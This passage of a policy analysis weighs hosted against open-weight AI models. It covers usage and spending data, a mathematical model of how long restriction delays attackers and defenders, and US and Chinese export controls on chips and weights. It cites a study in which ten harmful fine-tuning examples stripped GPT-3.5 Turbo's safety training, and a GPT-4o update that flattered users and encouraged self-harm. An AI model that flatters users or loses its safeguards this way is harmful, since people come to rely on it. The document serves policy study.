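Fable's own customers provide the most direct test of the cut-off's effect. In its first four days on Vercel, Fable drew 22 requests for every 100 sent to the older Opus 4.8. After it came back on 1 July, its daily volume was almost exactly what it had been before, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Vercel interprets this as the work returning, but from different customers.

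Vercel's percentage is consistent with most of the first customers leaving for good, but also with all of them coming back. Suppose 1,000 teams tried Fable in June. If 10,000 teams used it in July and 90% of them were new, the other 1,000 could be all of the original teams. If only 2,000 used it in July and 90% were new, at most 200 of the original teams came back. Fable had been on sale for only a few days before the order, so a large number of newcomers in July would be unsurprising.

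Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so the return of Fable's volume is good evidence that demand for the model persisted. It is weaker evidence about demand from large organisations, which may take months to approve a new supplier.

American companies' use of OpenRouter gives some support to the opposite view. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) relays a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% for Chinese models' share of those companies' token usage in July, and an estimate of 63% for the first week of that month, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Without a figure for early June, it is unclear how much of the increase followed the cut-off.

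A delayed reaction is also possible. Constellation Research reports that open-weight models reached a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August. But by then customers could also choose Kimi K3 and newer versions of DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models, so the rise has other plausible causes.

The cut-off probably moved little traffic in its first weeks, but it may have changed customers' plans. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, told Dawn that losing Fable, which he called a "game-changing model", made him see open models as an alternative. A customer like him could keep paying for Fable and also store a copy of GLM-5.2, but the stored copy would not appear in token counts.

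### Where the money goes

Closed developers have a much larger share of spending than of tokens. In July, the four Chinese open-weight developers had 36% of Vercel's tokens and 8.6% of spending, while Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending. Codesota found a similar difference on OpenRouter in April, when Anthropic had 12.3% of tokens and 46.3% of estimated spending, and DeepSeek had 6.3% and 0.9%. Both calculations use list prices, so they ignore private discounts.

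Anthropic's revenue grew through the cut-off. Evans (2026) gives its annualised revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in May. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a *Financial Times* figure of $65 billion for July, 38% above May. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic counts revenue before it pays the cloud companies that run its models, while OpenAI counts it afterwards.

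Annualised revenue is a projection. Evans explains that Anthropic multiplies its revenue from the previous 28 days by 13, so one busy month can raise the figure sharply. Revenue also depends on a few heavy users. Ramp, an American company that handles corporate spending, found that the top 1% of spenders among its customers accounted for about 80% of the business revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earned from Ramp customers. Those top spenders reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

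Few of Ramp's customers pay for open-weight models. Roytburg reports that 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. Fortune (2026), also citing Ramp data, reports that the share of AI-spending firms that pay for platforms serving such models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. The two percentages have different bases, and both leave out companies that run free downloads on hardware they already own. Vercel's customers, who build software for a living, use open-weight models more often. About one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production in June.

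Many companies that want to save money move to a cheaper closed model instead of an open-weight one. Among Ramp's customers, the share of use going to frontier models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September, and Ramp's chief economist named two mid-priced closed models, OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet, as beneficiaries. Fable 5 accounted for 8% of these customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8. When a customer moves from Fable to Sonnet, Anthropic loses revenue even though the customer is still renting a closed model.

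Other customers rarely switch models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI launched in 2024, was still the most common model in the March 2026 requests it examined. Datadog sells monitoring software, so its sample consists of companies with applications already running. Replacing a model in such an application means testing everything again, which gives an established host some protection from cheaper or better models.

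### Which work goes to which model

*State of AI* classed about 52% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 as roleplay, which includes interactive fiction and games, and 15% to 20% as programming. Chinese open models were used more for technical work, with about 33% of tokens in roleplay and 39% in programming and technology combined. An automatic classifier assigned these categories from the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to share them.

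Refusals help to explain why roleplay users have moved to open models. *State of AI* notes that these models often have fewer content filters and that users can customise them for fictional characters. Closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late in the year. These users wanted entertainment, so their move shows little about what a ministry or a security team would do.

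By 2026 open-weight models were doing more business work, but still mostly on tasks where mistakes do little harm. On Vercel, DeepSeek's share of personal-assistant tokens more than tripled in July, while Google's fell by more than half. In June, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app-building software alike. Vercel describes these as uses where errors have serious consequences.

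Open-weight and closed models can both be common within one field. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of Vercel's coding tokens, while Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the money spent on coding. A software company might use DeepSeek to summarise thousands of files and Claude to make a difficult change. Many developers were also reconsidering these choices often. Three in four of the large Vercel teams active in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months.

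Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 have begun to compete for the expensive jobs. Open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel stayed below 4% from April to June, then rose to 8.6% in July. Moonshot and Zhipu accounted for over 90% of the increase, and their tokens sold for more than 11 times DeepSeek's price. Customers who pay that much are probably choosing the models for their ability as well as their price. This competition threatens closed hosts more than DeepSeek's does, because they earn most of their revenue from difficult work.

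### Renting an open-weight model

Most of the customers in these figures have switched from one hosted provider to another. Vercel's token and spending shares count open-weight models only when one of four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu) serves its own model. A company that uses DeepSeek's own service or a third-party host is still renting, although it can move to another host of the same model if the service stops.

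If an American host won these customers back from DeepSeek, it would gain revenue and the ability to monitor their requests, but the number of organisations holding weights would stay the same. The data include almost none of the organisations that do hold weights. *State of AI* points out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their use may be growing elsewhere even as their share on OpenRouter falls.

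### National projects

State-backed projects that adapt a model to local needs are clearer cases of users holding the weights themselves. Adapting existing weights costs far less than training a frontier model. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen, having built earlier versions on American open-weight models. Qwen already handled many of the region's languages, so the team could concentrate on improving its performance in them. In Japan, the technology company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3 with government support.

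Announcements can exaggerate a state's commitment. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister presented a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The government soon distanced itself from the plan and described it as a private venture. It would be misleading to say that Malaysia has chosen DeepSeek as a state, although Malaysian companies remain free to use it.

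Most foreign partners in national AI programmes are American, according to the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, but a project with an American partner can still use a Chinese open-weight model.

The SEA-LION team wanted to retrain a model on regional languages and let others download the result. An ordinary hosted service does not allow this, so a subscription to a better general model would not have fully replaced Qwen.

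## What hosted access can prevent when rivals publish weights

A host can restrict access to a capability only until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which built almost as many working exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. How much this delay helps depends on who has to wait and what defenders do in the meantime.

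### Where open weights enter the argument

The case for hosting as a nonproliferation measure has five premises:

- The hosted model could help someone do serious harm.
- The people who would do that harm have no other source of similar help.
- The host can recognise and refuse them, and can stop anyone from stealing the weights.
- Making them wait reduces the harm they eventually do.
- The reduction is worth more than what legitimate users lose.

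Even a host with perfect filters and security can't prevent misuse if the people it refuses can download an equally capable open-weight model. Open weights also give defenders less time to prepare, because attackers get the capability sooner.

An open-weight model may replace a hosted one for some purposes and not for others. Once Kimi K3 was published, hosts could no longer keep strong web-programming ability scarce. But K3 did so much worse at attacking browsers that closed developers could still withhold that ability.

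### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recounts Kapoor and colleagues' argument that an open model should be compared with its substitutes. They also argued that both the benefits and the harms of open models arise because users can customise them and nobody can monitor them well.

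In tests by the British and American institutes, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten runs, while the best closed model succeeded in seven. Publishing the closed model's weights would therefore raise an attacker's chance of success on that task by about 60 percentage points, since the attacker can already use K3. A host can prevent that increase by keeping the closed model on its servers and refusing the attacker access. If a later open-weight model succeeded in six of ten runs, the host would prevent an increase of only about ten points.

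*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu (known internationally as Z.AI), uses marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and simpler checks for those well behind it. They add that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

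For open weights, the comparison should also cover what a skilled team could make the model do by retraining it. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user, from people who run a model unchanged to organisations with resources like a developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for the other kinds of user.

Marginal risk can mislead when each developer compares its model only with the previous release. Six releases that each add ten percentage points would raise an attacker's success rate from 10% to 70%, although none would look dangerous by itself. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and advise developers to review the cumulative trend.

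### Who has to wait

Commey's paper presents a mathematical model of release decisions that compares how long restriction delays different groups. In it, a laboratory already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. If it restricts access, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals look for a substitute, and so do defenders such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Either group might develop one, steal or distil the original, buy access through an intermediary, or use a competitor's release.

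Commey assumes that the time each group needs to find a substitute follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. The chance of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. The distribution is memoryless, so a group that has searched for a year without success is no closer to finding a substitute than one that has just started. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add.

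Suppose that access to the model gives a group useful capability q. Publishing the weights adds nothing for those who would have had a substitute by time t anyway. The average capability that publication adds at that time is therefore

q × e^(−λt)

The table uses Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The last row covers opportunists, who are attackers with few resources, assuming they have no other route.

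| Group | Average wait under restriction | Has a substitute within a year | Capability that publication adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 12.6 months | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunists | No end | 0% | q |

With these rates, restriction delays defenders for longer than the adversaries it is meant to stop. Commey calls this access inversion and proves that it occurs exactly when adversaries' rate is higher than defenders'. The proof compares the time each group can expect to spend with the capability, giving less weight to later years. At a discount rate ρ, that time is

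λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

At Commey's baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, sophisticated adversaries have the capability for the equivalent of 2.09 years and defenders for 1.90, out of a maximum of 2.86. The adversaries' advantage averages about two months, but in 42% of cases the defender would still find a substitute first.

The rates are illustrative. Commey says the evidence does not settle either of them, and different values can reverse the result. If the rate were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 0.82q for adversaries after a year and only 0.22q for defenders.

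Access inversion also does not show that publication is better, because opportunists gain the full q and there may be many of them. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: keeping control, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with minimal restrictions. Keeping control was best in 18.3% of the combinations. That share was 2.5% when the assumed harm from opportunists was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Keeping control was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

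The inversion result also assumes that the host turns defenders away and they have to find a substitute. A host could instead admit many of them immediately. If it admitted a share a of defenders on the first day and the rest waited 17.1 months on average, the average wait across all defenders would be (1 − a) × 17.1 months. This equals the adversaries' 12.6 months when a is about 0.26, so on Commey's rates, a host that immediately served more than about a quarter of defenders would delay adversaries longer than defenders on average. However, those defenders would also need the models to answer their requests. In July 2026, Hugging Face had access to frontier models but could not use them to analyse an attack.

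### When a rival publishes after six months

Commey includes competitors' open releases among the routes that make up each rate. The following calculation, which is not in Commey's paper, extends the model by treating a rival's release separately. The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 now cover only the other routes, such as theft and distillation. The calculation assumes that a rival publishes an adequate substitute L years after the host's model appears, and that everyone still waiting gets it then.

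Each group's wait ends either when it finds its own substitute or at L, whichever comes first. The average wait is

(1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

| Rival publishes after | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.6 months | 17.1 months | No end |
| 12 months | 7.7 months | 8.6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 4.8 months | 5.1 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 2.8 months | 3 months |

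Six months is within the range of recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability. If a rival releases weights at that point, the difference between adversaries' and defenders' waits falls from four and a half months to about nine days. The exact rates also matter much less. They should arguably be lower now that they exclude a rival's release, but halving both would lengthen the waits only to 5.3 and 5.5 months.

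The rival's release makes the greatest difference to opportunists. The host could otherwise have kept them out for as long as it controlled the weights, but the release shortens that to six months. They still wait longer than anyone else, so hosting delays a criminal with little money or skill more than it delays an intelligence service.

Three months after launch, publishing the host's own weights would add 0.79q of capability for sophisticated adversaries and 0.84q for defenders. From the sixth month, it would add nothing for any group, because they could all use the rival's model instead.

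### What the calculation leaves out

Access in the model is all or nothing. A real substitute may be good enough to find a flaw in a program but not to run a whole attack, so the rival's release may end the delay for one task but not the other. In the extension, everyone can also use the rival's model on the day it is released. If opportunists needed another three months to get a cheap enough version, their wait would be nine months instead of six.

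In Commey's model, the groups' waiting times are independent, which excludes any event that would end every group's wait at once, such as thieves stealing the host's weights and posting them online.

The date of the rival's release may also depend on what the host does. Publishing a frontier model would give rivals something to study and build on, so withholding it may delay their next release. But rivals could also distill the model through the hosted service, which could bring that release forward. The extension treats L as fixed, so it leaves out both effects.

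Above all, a delay in months does not measure harm. A table of waiting times can show that a policy has little effect on a group, but not how much damage that group would do. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how many attackers would be enabled only by an easy public release, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how often a host's controls block legitimate defensive work.

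### What defenders can do with a few months

A delay is most useful when defenders can finish work before it ends. In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. Project Glasswing gave its partners this kind of early access, although Anthropic did not promise to publish the weights afterwards. Commey compares the window to telling a software company about a flaw before announcing it, so that the company can prepare a fix.

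The window succeeds if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

A rival's open release ends the window just as the host's own would. The table shows the chance of success with Commey's baseline rate for adversaries. On average, the fast defender deploys after 4.8 months (μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline) and the slow one after two years (μ = 0.5).

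| Length of window | Fast defender | Slow defender |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 10% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 12 months | 70% | 26% |
| No limit | 72% | 34% |

Going from slow to fast deployment in a six-month window raises the chance of success by 42 percentage points. Doubling the window for a slow defender raises it by only eight or nine points. A host with a few months' lead would therefore do more good by helping its partners fix flaws quickly than by trying to extend its lead slightly. Even an unlimited window doesn't guarantee success, because an adversary may find a substitute first.

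Under Commey's baseline assumptions, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, followed by publication with safeguards. Commey cautions against reading this as a recommendation, partly because the result is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. If a rival published after six months, the window would end after less than a third of its planned length.

After someone finds a flaw, defenders still have to confirm it, write and test a patch, and get users to install it. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 exploited flaws whose fixes were already public but had not reached users. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies them and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on repair times, so it is too early to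 say whether Gold Eagle shortens the process.

Developers of open-weight models can use defender-first windows too. Tse and colleagues report that Zhipu, citing GLM-5.3's potential for both attack and defence, let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings before it widened access and eventually published the weights. This is the company's own account, and the framework includes no figure for how many flaws the partners fixed. If other open-weight developers did the same, defenders would get some warning even when the host's lead had run out.

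A delay of a few months helps much less when a defence takes years to develop. Suppose that publishing a model creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster, perhaps from an engineered pathogen, until a defence is ready ten years from now. The total risk is about 9.6%, and delaying publication by six months reduces it to about 9.1%. But if a software company needs six months to patch a flaw, the same delay gives it time to finish before the model is published.

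The half-point reduction in the first example is still worth having, because such a disaster could kill millions of people. But most of the danger remains, and removing it depends on what governments do during the ten years. Tse and colleagues mention compulsory screening of DNA orders as one way to make society more resilient. If the warning from a hosted model led governments to introduce an effective defence a year earlier, the risk would fall by almost another percentage point.

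Hosts can also gain a similar lead with each new model. If open-weight models stay six months behind, defenders with hosted access get new tools six months before attackers who rely on open weights. This lead helps against flaws in new software, provided that defenders install patches as fast as researchers find the flaws.

### Computing power

Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs machines to run them. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because serving and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so most individuals can't run the full model themselves.

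The need for computing power limits large-scale misuse more than it limits a single attempt. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon and help with a failed experiment needs far less computing power than a company serving thousands of customers. Attackers can also rent access to a published model from a third-party host. At AISI's estimated cost per run, a thousand attempts at its simulated network attack would cost about $1,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $46,000 with GLM-5.2. The host might notice the attempts if it looked for misuse, but the attacker could try another host.

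The hardware barrier also falls over time for any given level of ability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Smaller models that match an older large one can run on ordinary computers, where no cloud company sees the requests. The need for expensive hardware therefore adds to the delay before an opportunist can use a new capability, but it will not keep that capability scarce permanently.

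US policy increasingly aims to control computing power. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

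That limit is too high to stop a company from running a published model. A foreign data centre could rent a Chinese firm eleven clusters of 64 H100s and stay below it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers computing power rented through intermediaries, and it can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts providing the restricted access. The rule is therefore better suited to obstructing the training and large-scale operation of new models than to stopping a small group from misusing an old one.

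Chip controls could still help a host by slowing its rivals. Commey points out that this works only on models that have yet to be trained, because a Chinese laboratory that has finished a model can publish it regardless of its chip supply. If the controls postponed a rival's release from six months to twelve, the average delay for sophisticated adversaries in the extended model above would rise from 4.8 months to 7.7, and opportunists would wait a year.

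Smuggling weakens this effect. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case from 2025 against a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Still, copying a file is much easier than hiding thousands of chips and the power they need.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has also tried to control weights directly, with an exception for models that are already public. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which added an export control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models. Sending such weights to any user in any country would have required a licence, with some exceptions, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

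The exception for open weights follows the logic of marginal risk. Requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would burden lawful exporters without keeping the file from anyone. Similarly, withholding the weights of a model that is weaker than the best published one may protect trade secrets, but it does little to prevent proliferation.

But the exception for published weights also made the control easy to escape. A developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to a guarded data centre in an allied country, but not to publish them worldwide. The rule could limit the spread of a capability only while every developer that had it kept its weights closed, and a Chinese laboratory could publish its own without breaking American law.

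The AI Diffusion Rule can't tell us whether a control on closed weights would work, because it was abandoned before companies had to comply on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Despite its title, Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes an instruction to officials not to enforce the rule, rather than a formal repeal.

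The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, whether the announcement counted as a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the office found the plan to repeal the rule was not yet a final action, but the decision not to enforce it did count as a rule.

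A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The weight control was therefore still formally in effect when Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but Commerce had told its officials to ignore it and sent a private letter instead. Commerce can presumably still send such letters, but American developers no longer face a standing licence requirement specific to AI weights, while the controls on chips have become stricter.

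### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to advanced AI can make it less safe by moving its use to places where nobody can supervise it. If people cannot get advanced AI through approved channels, some will use unauthorised tools and some will turn to providers outside Western regulation. Countries without their own computing power will also become more dependent on foreign clouds. The amount of dangerous use might stay the same while regulators see less of it.

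The evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling, which shows that buyers evade hardware controls, and a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people evade workplace bans, but many of those tools were probably hosted services whose providers could see every request. Neither the smuggling nor the survey shows how many people would download weights after a host refused them. The June cut-off seems to have moved little traffic in its first weeks, although Hugging Face turned to a model on its own machines when hosted models refused its requests.

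Gomes's argument also applies more to denying access than to hosting itself. Gomes expects restriction to keep more users where auditors can see them when it is combined with monitored cloud services and subsidised access than when it comes without supervised alternatives. A hosted-access regime would be of the first kind. It would still displace the people it refused or priced out, and a malicious user who moved to a downloaded model would no longer leave records with the host.

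Hosting does not automatically protect a model's safeguards either. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to retrain the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise its safety training. Unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, a host can inspect training examples or withdraw the customisation service. But a host that offers customisation without such checks gives up part of the advantage that justifies hosting.

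### Whether a short delay is worth its cost

Critics also doubt that the danger justifies restricting open models. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* found little evidence that open models had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. It argues that keeping them permanently behind closed models would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. It recommends that governments allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a danger that cheaper measures cannot reduce.

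That assessment needs updating for cyberattacks, because GLM-5.3 has built working exploits for Firefox. The essay's warning about dependence looks stronger now that the US government has forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The essay also allows for outside testing before an open release, which would take some time. It objects more to a permanent gap than to a developer spending a few months checking a model.

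The main reason to accept a delay is that publication is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

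A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them, so waiting keeps its options open. Waiting is most valuable soon after a model appears, when testers are still discovering what it can do. A host's restrictions also make the most difference then, because no rival has yet published a comparable model. Casper and colleagues recommend research into staged releases, in which a developer gives partial access first and watches for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish.

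Restricting access to a model cannot deny a capability to an adversary that already has a substitute. Commey considers a state that already has an adequate model, and concludes that continued restriction makes sense only if the misuse and rare disasters it prevents among other people outweigh what defenders lose. A government might reasonably accept that loss to restrict a capability that would let thousands of unskilled people attack hospitals, but it would have less reason to if only a few intelligence services could use the capability.

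How much waiting hurts users also depends on what the host offers in the meantime. A cyber agency that can rent the strongest model and get useful answers gives up some privacy and independence for six months but still has the capability. A team like SEA-LION's, which needs weights it can retrain and redistribute, has to use an older model until someone publishes a better one.

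## Whether capable open-weight models will keep coming

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models and were still doing so in November 2026, but none of them has to continue. On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the largest and most capable models. A month later, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent the chips they need to train new models. If strong releases stopped, users could keep the models they had, but hosted models would pull further ahead.

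### Why developers publish weights

Models are expensive to train, so a company needs a commercial reason to give one away. For Chinese companies, the main reason has been reach. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that they gained trust by publishing their weights and architectures, and that this won them users and a reputation abroad but lost them revenue. A foreign company unfamiliar with Moonshot, for example, can test Kimi K3 on its own machines before deciding whether to deal with Moonshot.

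A developer short of chips also loses fewer sales by publishing its model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that its customers want 100 units of work a month but its machines can supply only 60. If it publishes the weights and third-party hosts supply the other 40, it has lost no sales. If it later gets enough machines to supply all 100, those 40 units become lost revenue. Limits on Chinese companies' access to chips may therefore strengthen their reasons to publish, even while slowing down their next models.

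Some companies profit from what other people do with open models. Wider use of open AI increases demand for Nvidia's chips, systems and software, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Nvidia can therefore give away a model that would be a poor investment for a company with nothing else to sell.

The Chinese government has encouraged openness too. At the 2026 World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping urged countries to support open source and share technology. A Chinese company can present publishing its weights as a contribution to national policy as well as a way to find customers.

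### What pulls them back

The strongest reason for developers to stop releasing open-weight models is lost revenue. Third-party hosts that did not pay to train a model can sell access to it at close to the cost of running it, and the developer has to compete with them. In July 2026, four Chinese open-weight developers accounted for over a third of the tokens processed on Vercel's service but less than a tenth of the spending.

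Developers can recover some of this income without closing their models completely. They can, for example, sell a model as a service before publishing it, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, or require large hosts to sign an agreement. Alibaba has gone further by offering its newest large model, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by subscription. It may still release the model openly later, but this shows that a leading publisher is willing to keep its best model to itself for a time.

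Developers also have less reason to publish their weights as models grow. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 to 36 H200 accelerators. Few of the developers and researchers whose goodwill Alibaba has sought could run such a model themselves, so publishing it would mainly benefit rival hosts.

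Developers also have to consider how people might misuse a dangerous model. A criminal attack traced to a published Chinese model could bring foreign sanctions, and an attack on a Chinese hospital or bank could bring trouble at home. Zhipu let security partners test GLM-5.3 before releasing it, which suggests that at least one publisher takes these risks seriously.

### China's draft export controls

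Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes closed-door talks led by the Commerce Ministry and involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

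On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibited and 17 restricted technologies among the AI entries (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

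Under the draft, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and architecture design. It also includes methods for training and running the model more efficiently, so a company could need a licence to export useful software even if it didn't export the weights.

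No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. The limit on parameters is more restrictive because Chinese developers favour the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six operations per working parameter per token:

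Training operations ≈ 6 × working parameters × training tokens

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. By this rule, Moonshot would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If the model used all its parameters for every token, about 6 trillion tokens would be enough. Kimi K3 can therefore be well above the size limit while staying well below the computation limit.

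ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek and Zhipu had none, but both had models near or above one trillion parameters, and their next ones could exceed two trillion. A developer could also design a model to stay just under that size.

The top-ten condition is the hardest to predict. It can apply to overall performance, specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or another measure, and the draft names no official ranking. A cheap model with modest abilities might qualify because many people use it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 552 billion parameters, is far below the size limit but could still be a restricted model on this basis.

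The effect of these conditions would also change over time. As models grow, more of them will exceed the fixed limits on size and computation unless the ministry raises those limits, which it says it may do as technology advances. A place in the top ten is temporary, so if Beijing refused licences for top-ten models but allowed weaker ones, a small model could be exported once ten others had overtaken it. Open-weight releases would then continue but lag further behind the frontier.

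Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. The draft would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exemption from the restriction if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions. The draft would also prohibit certain technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws if the methods meet set benchmarks.

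### Whether publishing weights is an export

The draft would treat the first publication of a restricted model's weights as an export, but with easier licensing. The ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), list open-sourcing AI technology among the exports eligible for automatic licences.

The separate exemption for technology in the public domain applies only to weights that are already public, as National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains, so a developer would have to go through licensing to release an unpublished model. Once the weights were public, anyone could copy or host them without a Chinese export licence.

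| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls, though "lightweight" has no definition |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign company | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
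| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export that qualifies for easier licensing |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Most businesses use hosted models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Exempting API access gives developers a reason to prefer renting out their models. National Law Review advises foreign companies that a contract for a hosted service may be easier to fulfil than one that requires delivery of weights. It also warns that moving weights to a server abroad can count as an export even if customers there never receive them.

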